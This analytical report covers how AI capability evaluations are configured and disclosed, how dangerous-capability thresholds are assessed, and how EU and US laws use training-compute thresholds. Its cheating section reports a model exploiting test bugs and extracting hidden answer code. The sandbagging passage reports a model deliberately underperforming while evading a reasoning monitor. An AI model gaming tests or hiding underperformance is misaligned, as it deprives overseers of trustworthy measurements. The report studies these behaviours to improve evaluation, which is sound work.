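Several organisations have tried to standardise parts of this record. ARC Prize has a testing policy, and UK AISI's Inspect writes a log of every run. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It took comments until the end of March. NAAIMES's guidance from July still links to that draft.

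The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, maintains Every Eval Ever, a shared file format for results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

| Standard | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
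| ARC Prize's policy | Public configuration file with model name, reasoning level and token limits; harness; any tools | Repeated runs and margins of error |
| Inspect logs | Prompts, responses, scores and settings of each run | The benchmark's construction and limitations |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Protocol settings, trials per task, statistical analysis, sharing of data, qualified claims | Any obligation to follow it |
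| Every Eval Ever | Source, model and result, with places for temperature, output cap, prompt and reasoning | Any obligation to fill in those settings |
| STREAM, version 1 | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of runs, uncertainty, human comparison | Separate questions in its summary checklist on effort, harness and token budget |

ARC Prize lets others inspect more of its work than most testers do. It publishes its testing code and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of the games. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it promises to explain why. But it runs each configuration once, so readers can't see how much results would vary between runs.

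Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to a similar weakness in NIST's draft, which treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment reports running 14 models five times on each task and argues that repetition should be a basic requirement. Two agents with equal averages may fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. A customer can assign the tasks that the first agent always fails to a person, but can't do that for the second. Heron 2 would be a mixture of the two, since it never solved 29 tasks and solved another 36 only sometimes.

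NIST continues its work on the margin of error in publication AI 800-3. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that a more elaborate statistical model often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The simple formula is still much better than reporting no interval.

The Every Eval Ever format has had the same ambiguity that a disclosure should remove. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* for version 0.2.2, one reviewer asked whether two tests of the same model with different settings should share an identifier, since the identifier contained the model's name but not the settings. Another replied that every new test gets its own. That keeps the two files separate, but someone who sees only the identifiers still can't tell which run used high effort. One published version of the format also requires the time a result was collected but makes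 the time of the test optional, although the time of the test is the one needed to identify the model behind an alias.

STREAM differs from the others because it also covers what the result means. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they set those conditions beforehand. They also want developers to document any change to a published test. For its report on o3, for instance, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but the score was no longer comparable with other ProtocolQA scores. The summary checklist covers effort, harness and token budget only through one question, about whether the report describes elicitation "in sufficient detail". A developer could answer yes and still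 leave out the effort level.

A tester can use more than one standard. Inspect can write the log, existing software can convert it to Every Eval Ever's format, and STREAM's questions can guide the written report.

### ARC Prize's $10,000 cap

ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, including runs on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize published costs of $17,332 to $49,791 for the twelve configurations of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, so all twelve exceeded the limit.

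Several things could explain the gap between the reported cost and the policy's cap. ARC Prize reports costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies, so its own bill may have been lower. It may count each of the 55 games as a run, in which case even the most expensive configuration averaged only about $900 per run. It may also have made an exception for Astra or left an old cap in place. The policy discusses Astra's two harnesses, so ARC Prize has revised it since the launch without changing the cap.

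The policy doesn't make clear which of these is right, and the answer affects comparisons. A model whose run was stopped by the cap at $10,000 would have had a much smaller budget than Astra. The published cost of each run is therefore a better guide than the cap to what ARC Prize spent. ARC Prize could remove the doubt by stating in each configuration file which spending limit applied and whether the run reached it.

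### How often reports give the settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit so far. The team collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, then checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric had the temperature and output cap and, for agent tests, also the harness, plan and limits. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The output cap was missing in 95.6%, and no agent result gave the plan or the limits.

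Reuel and colleagues also compared how developers and outside parties reported scores for the same 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside parties disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers disclosed 0.0%.

The figure of exactly zero probably reflects how the scores were collected as much as what developers publish. The database takes in results from leaderboards, converted logs and volunteers' contributions, so a setting that a company gave in a footnote or a system card may not have been copied with the score. Some of the results with no temperature also come from models that don't let users set one. And the short list doesn't include reasoning effort, so a result could pass the check even if the setting that matters most for many current models was missing. The audit is good evidence that public collections rarely include the settings behind a score, but weaker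 evidence that developers never disclose them. McFadyen and colleagues read the original reports and found that a minority did give a token budget.

Readers can rarely make up for missing settings by checking another party's score. In the audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

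### Secrets, hazards, cost and hidden settings

Companies have reasons to keep a few fields private. A harness, for example, may have taken months to build, and its prompts are easy to copy. A competitor learns very little from most others, such as the effort level, token budget, number of attempts or scoring rule. For the harness, the company can publish a hash (a short code calculated from the files that changes if anybody edits them) and show the files to an auditor in confidence. The auditor can confirm that those files produced the score. The company can also report a second score from a public harness, which anyone can check.

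Some details might help an attacker, such as the questions in a biological weapons test or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Canada's industry department, ISED, similarly distinguishes what the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer should each receive in *What information should AI evaluators share?* If a dataset is too dangerous to release, the department suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked it, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

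A weakness of this arrangement is that the developer decides what counts as dangerous. Reasoning effort, attempts and budgets are rarely dangerous to disclose, so they should stay in the public part. A statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" could mean it spent a week with the full logs or an hour with some slides. To be useful, the statement has to specify which fields the institute saw, whether it reran anything, and who paid for the work.

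Test questions can also need protection because published questions end up in training data. ISED suggests withholding some of them, and warns that the share may have to be large because developers can generate new training material from the questions they see. A tester who does this can still publish the number of questions, their source and a few examples.

Cost is a valid objection to repeating tests, since running an expensive agent test three times instead of once triples the bill. Writing down a setting, however, costs almost nothing. NAAIMES doesn't specify which practices a tester with little money should prioritize. A tester who can afford only one run can say so and calculate an interval from the variation between tasks. Filling in forms also takes work, and Reuel and colleagues point out that people have seldom kept up earlier schemes that relied on it. It is more realistic for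 the testing software to write most of the record and for the tester to add the purpose, exclusions and conflicts of interest.

Testers can't see some settings, such as the precision of a closed model's weights or the system prompt in a chat app. A complete disclosure marks these as "unknown" and includes the date and the saved requests and responses, so that later findings about the service can be matched to the run. Providers could reduce the unknowns by including the settings they applied in every response, as OpenAI's API already does for reasoning effort. A provider may also be willing to tell an auditor what it won't tell the public. The auditor could then confirm that the tested weights were the ones customers get, a confirmation that Arena's users didn't have when they voted on Llama 4 Maverick.

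## Choosing the configuration for dangerous-capability evaluations

In dangerous-capability evaluations, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. An underestimate may lead a company to release a dangerous model without enough protection, whereas an overestimate leads to unnecessary restrictions for some customers. For most other benchmarks, errors of the same size in either direction are about equally misleading.

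A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model was tested with at least what a capable misuser could obtain, including a way around its refusals, the highest reasoning effort, a good harness and enough tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound because more training, longer runs or another harness could bring out abilities that the tests missed.

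High scores can also mislead. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test built from known security flaws, even at the lowest effort level OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra saw some of the flaws in training. On an internal version that uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra fully succeeded on 31.5%.

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, and one rated Critical can attack well-defended real systems without human help. In biology, a model rated High can meaningfully help a novice with a known threat, and the Critical rating includes helping an expert develop a new one. A third category, self-improvement, covers the ability to do AI research.

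When a model must pass every test to receive a rating, one weak configuration can decide the result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model had to pass three cybersecurity tests to count as High, so a poor harness on any one of them could have kept a dangerous model below that level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (three runs at each of 34 tasks). If CVE-Bench separated the two models, chance or a small change of settings could have given them the same rating.

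### The checkpoint and its refusals

The test should use the weights that people will get, or stronger ones. UK AISI's first evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview used the older of two checkpoints it received. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anyone who relied on the first evaluation would have underestimated the later model of the same name.

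The next choice is whether to test a version that refuses dangerous requests. A refusal earns no marks, but a misuser may get past it by rewording the request. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than similar models because it declined or only partly answered 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's remedy is to count such responses as successes, which gives the highest score the model could have had. GPT-6 Astra's results on the four biology tests for the High level show the effect:

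| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changed the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test. That test has 60 questions, so these percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, instead excludes refused questions from its scores. Astra would then score 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold, although the questions it refused may have been harder than the rest.

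A more direct method is to test a version of the model without the refusals, which developers call "helpful-only" or "railfree". OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on three of the four current biology tests for the Critical level and used the better result. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two of them. On the third, predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. Some of these differences are probably noise, but they are a reason to run both versions instead of assuming that the helpful-only one gives an upper limit.

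For Anthropic's Fable 5, readers can look at the results for Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards.

"Safeguards off" is also ambiguous, because a model may refuse by itself or a separate classifier may block the response. The nonprofit SecureBio tested one checkpoint in several variants for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with the biology classifiers off rarely refused requests on one hazardous benchmark. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A tester who recorded only "GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off" could therefore have reported almost no refusals or only refusals, depending on the variant.

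### Effort and stronger tiers

A modest token limit can change which of two models looks more dangerous. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 security challenges, GPT-6 Sol outscored GPT-5.6 Sol when both used a similar number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% when it used many more tokens, while GPT-6 Sol's highest score was 22.1%.

Companies also sell modes that use more computation than the ordinary model, and they have not always tested these separately. When o3-pro came out in 2025 without its own system card, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that system cards are meant to cover more than the model. He said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar, it should say so. For GPT-5's pro version, which was the same model with parallel computation, OpenAI did not rerun the safety evaluations and explained that the ordinary model's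 results were "strong proxies". Critics later complained that the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again said it was using the ordinary model as a proxy for Pro.

How well the ordinary model's score works as a proxy for a pro mode's depends on how OpenAI tested the ordinary model. On tests where OpenAI already takes a vote among 32 answers, more parallel computation probably adds little. On tests that allow one answer, a pro mode might score noticeably higher, which matters if the ordinary score is just below a threshold. Relying on the proxy was less risky in biology, because OpenAI already treated the GPT-5 series as High there. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had not rated any model High before GPT-5.3-Codex, so testing a pro mode separately could have changed the safeguards that mode needed.

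Similar reasoning applies to Google's Gemini Deep Think and to the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20. For the multi-agent version of Grok, testing one agent is an especially weak substitute for testing the group.

The Next Web (2026) reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra also has a Pro variant for paying customers. OpenAI's most demanding cybersecurity test of Astra used the Codex harness at Ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). This setup gave Astra far more computation than a single attempt would, though it doesn't replace a test of Pro. Testing Pro as well could not have raised the cybersecurity rating, because Astra had already reached Critical, the highest level in the framework.

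For smaller models, the question is instead which tests a company can skip. OpenAI did not run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. A model that does worse on easier tests will usually do worse on harder ones, but not always. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, came slightly closer to the Critical threshold than Astra on two of the four tests. On a third, the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closer than either. Skipping Luna was reasonable because all three models were well short of the thresholds, but it would have been less reasonable if the larger models had been only a few points short.

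### Configurations in recent safety tests

OpenAI's system card and outside testers describe these configurations. The last row is from the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the METR row is from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tester and test | Version of the model | Settings and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, biology (High) | Ordinary | Scores with and without refusals counted as successes |
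| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, biology (Critical) | Ordinary, plus helpful-only on three of four tests | The better of the two results |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, expert-led cybersecurity | Astra in Codex | Ultra effort, up to 64 subagents, first success within 12 hours (operating system) or after 29 hours (browser) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, biology (High) | Sol and Luna separately | One answer per question on three tests, a vote of 32 on the fourth |
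| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, ExploitBench | Sol and Luna separately | Max effort, credit combined over five attempts |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra, biology | Prerelease and helpful-only checkpoints | Production classifiers off, refused questions left out |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, software tasks | Access to the final checkpoint and a railfree version | ReAct harness, access to raw reasoning |
| AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated network | Cyber safeguards disabled | 12 runs |

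Most of these tests use a setup that ordinary customers don't have, such as one with fewer safeguards, so they are better evidence of what the weights can do than of what the public product will do.

### Harness and budget

Someone misusing a model can choose any harness, so the tester has to look for one that gets strong performance from it. Starace cites research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If a capability threshold had been set between those scores, the same weights would have fallen below it in the first case and above it in the second.

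The developer's own product is not always the strongest choice. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness but less than an hour in Codex, although METR could not run exactly the same tasks in both. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not independently verify, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. An outside tester can do little about a technique it doesn't know about, so its report should state such assurances.

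The token budget is harder to settle because a test can stop while the model is still making progress. McFadyen and colleagues' study of large token budgets includes two sets of cybersecurity results. One covers 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to get into a system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

The other is a single long simulation of a network attack, scored by how many of 32 steps the model completes. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it lacked the ability to get further, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

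"Still improving" has a specific meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of the curve as:

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

This is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a gain of at least 1 point counted as improvement. The second half of a model's budget doubles the tokens used, and log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, so the model needed to gain only about 0.3 points in that half. Two late successes would be enough on the capture-the-flag tasks, which had 355 runs (five at each of 71 tasks), as would one more step in one of five runs on the network simulation.

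All ten models passed this low bar, so 50 million tokens did not reveal a ceiling for any of them, though much larger budgets might not raise their scores much. The problem may also grow with each generation. Newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, with the largest gains on the harder ones, so a budget that was enough for an older model may cut off a newer one partway through a task it can do.

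A finding of "below the threshold" should therefore include the budget and the slope, meaning how many points the score gains per tenfold increase in budget. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 50% with 50 million tokens, which cost $100 per attempt. With a slope of 10 points, it would reach the threshold at about $1,000 per attempt. With a slope of 2 points, it would need five tenfold increases, or $10 million per attempt. Only the second result would reassure most people. Both calculations assume a constant slope, which becomes less likely the further one extrapolates.

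Someone misusing a model can also try many times. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra, found that the model solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but that its average success rate was 59%. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can safely fail. Someone working on a private copy of a program can keep trying, so the relevant figure is how many scenarios the model solved at least once. The average success rate matters more against a company that watches its network, where one failed attempt may give the attacker away. OpenAI made a similar distinction for GPT-5.3-Codex. It used pass@12 for capture-the-flag tasks but pass@1 for CVE-Bench, partly because an attacker who needs fewer attempts is harder to detect.

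### Cheating and deliberate failure

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring decision can matter even after the tester has fixed the model and harness. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the model's raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up Codex. METR then began its usual time-horizon measurement.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

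| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The standard rule may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success is too generous when a real project would offer no such shortcut. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

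The scoring of cheating affected estimates much less a few models earlier. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor was at least 24. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

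METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgment is reasonable, but it rests less on METR's own test than the word "evaluation" might suggest. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

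A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

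Astra was following instructions in that test, so the result is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But the result does make a low score less trustworthy if the only check on it was to read the model's written reasoning. Testers should at least ask for the full reasoning, because the summaries that customers see can be incomplete. In UK AISI's long cybersecurity runs with Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

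### Later improvements and new tests

The best configuration on the day of the test may not stay the best for long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled within weeks of the model's release because OpenAI changed the harness. If a safety threshold had been between the two scores, a finding that the system was below it would have been out of date in the same month.

METR accounted for such progress in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model internally before the release, and projected time horizons six months ahead. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This was about five times the measured value but still below the level that METR thought would pose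 a catastrophic risk.

In hindsight, the allowance looks about right under METR's standard scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol came out a few months after the forecast period and scored 11.3 hours, although METR used a newer version of its task suite. Under either of the other ways of treating cheating, its score would have been far above the projection. METR also warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, so an allowance based on past growth needs an expiry date.

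Some changes call for a new test before that date. OpenAI's recent releases include several kinds:

| Change | Example | Tests worth repeating |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | All those near a threshold, plus a sample of the rest |
| New member of a family | GPT-6.1 Terra | The full set, unless a stronger relative is far below the threshold |
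| New mode with more computation | A pro or multi-agent mode | Those that allowed one answer or a small budget |
| New product around the same weights | Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents | Long agent tasks, in the new harness |
| Wider access or fewer safeguards | A programme for approved users | Tests of the safeguards |
| Better elicitation elsewhere | The new ARC-AGI-3 harness | Agent tasks on which the model did poorly |

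OpenAI issued new safety documents for the first two examples: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added tests of how the agents behave in the new harness, such as whether malicious emails could trick them into sending private information. These behavioural tests can't replace a test of what Astra could do in the same harness for someone trying to misuse it.

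A rating for "Sol" or "Astra" means little without the version number, because ratings can change within months. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High but not Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol is now rated Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement.

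Waiting until public release to run the first test may also be too late, because a model that can speed up AI research or hack its way out of a test environment could do harm while only the company's staff have access. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use, and the company now requires models of this class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

### Maximum settings or the product as deployed

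Tests at maximum settings can overstate what ordinary misusers could do. In OpenAI's expert-led test, Astra worked for 29 hours with up to 64 subagents before it first broke a web browser's defences. The experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Few amateurs could set up or pay for work on that scale, though a government or a well-funded criminal group might.

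But maximum capability isn't always expensive. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and the model broke in on all 12 runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, which almost anyone could afford. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

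The Zero Energy result is also limited because the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The estimated cost would not stop an ordinary misuser, but the test can't show whether the safeguards would.

That requires a test of the product as deployed. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Such a test is informative about today's public product, but someone intent on misuse might steal the weights, find a new way around the refusals or take over an approved customer's account.

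"As deployed" also means different things for different customers. OpenAI tested whether Astra would demonstrate that security flaws can be exploited. It completed 2.4% of these requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders. The 2.4% figure would badly understate what someone with a stolen Daybreak account could do.

To decide whether a model needs safeguards at all, a company should therefore test it at maximum settings with the safeguards off. If the model is over the threshold, the company then has to test whether the safeguards work in each product it sells. McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both ends of the budget range, because large budgets are informative about well-funded groups and small ones about everyone else. Publishing the cost of each successful run would let readers judge who could afford to repeat it.

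For a model below the threshold, the finding should state how far the test went. The university group that tested the invented Heron 2 might write:

"Heron 2 (14 September snapshot, helpful-only version, max effort, best of three harnesses) solved 38% of the tasks with 50 million tokens (about $100) per attempt. The threshold is 60%. The score was rising by 4 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. We allow 10 points for better harnesses over the next six months and will retest after any change to the weights or any new mode."

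After the allowance, 12 points remain, or three tenfold increases. An attempt that reached the threshold would then cost about $100,000. Most individuals could not afford that but a government could, so the group should also say which of them the threshold is meant to cover.

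## Applying training-compute thresholds when capability also depends on use

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers must test and report on their models. Training compute is the same for every configuration of the same weights, so whether a model meets the threshold doesn't depend on its reasoning effort or harness.

### What each law counts and what it calls a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

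Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, the main run that builds its general abilities. It still counts as the same model after any later changes by the same provider, before or after release, so one model can include many snapshots. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol would count as one model if they came from the same pretraining run. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 certainly count as one model because they have the same weights.

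Providers generally count all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate models that assign rewards in reinforcement learning. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a model estimated at 0.9 × 10^25 could actually be above the threshold.

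A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose a model with systemic risk was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 5 × 10^24. Under this test, the company is not a provider if it knows the original figure, because it has added about 8%, but it is one if it can't find out or estimate that figure, because it has exceeded the substitute threshold.

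California's *SB 53* sets a higher threshold and counts training compute more simply. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the total includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and the law has no counterpart to the EU's rule that all later versions are one model. Instead, a developer has to publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide what qualifies.

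New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers.

The amendment matters for small models. The December version, as described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained with the larger model or its outputs) if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, relies on the threshold of 10^26 operations instead.

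### What developers have to report

In the EU, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. The provider reports the compute to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

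The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California requires a public report at or before release. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) adds that developers must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the state receives summaries of the assessments for models in internal use and keeps them confidential. Some of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

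California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's final law allows 72 hours, MultiState reports.

### Changes and proposals in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to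 an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. It also reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

US federal legislation could displace both state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days earlier, President Trump signed an executive order setting up what Mollenkamp describes as voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

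Two of the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a separate Senate draft that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.

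### How small a single run is

Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for a given token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a run of 10 million tokens, the calculation is:

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

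Five million runs of 2 × 10^18 FLOP each would equal the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 50 million would equal the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. The same model would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The estimate for a run leaves out several things:

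- The model also compares each token with the earlier text. In a typical dense model of this size, this could double the computation once the text reaches about 100,000 tokens.
- An agent rereads its history on every turn, and providers store much of that work. If the 10 million tokens include stored text, the true figure could be several times lower.
- A harness may call other models, such as one that selects the best answer.
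- Developers rarely publish the number of active parameters in closed models, so the 100 billion is only an example.

Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, it would take 50,000 runs to match the EU threshold. The thresholds don't count such runs anyway. Suppose the model's training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American ones:

| Way of using the model | Inference compute per task | Training compute |
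|---|---|---|
| One run of 10 million tokens | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Higher effort, with ten times the tokens | 2 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 attempts | 2 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^25 |
| A better harness, with a sixth of the tokens | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^25 |

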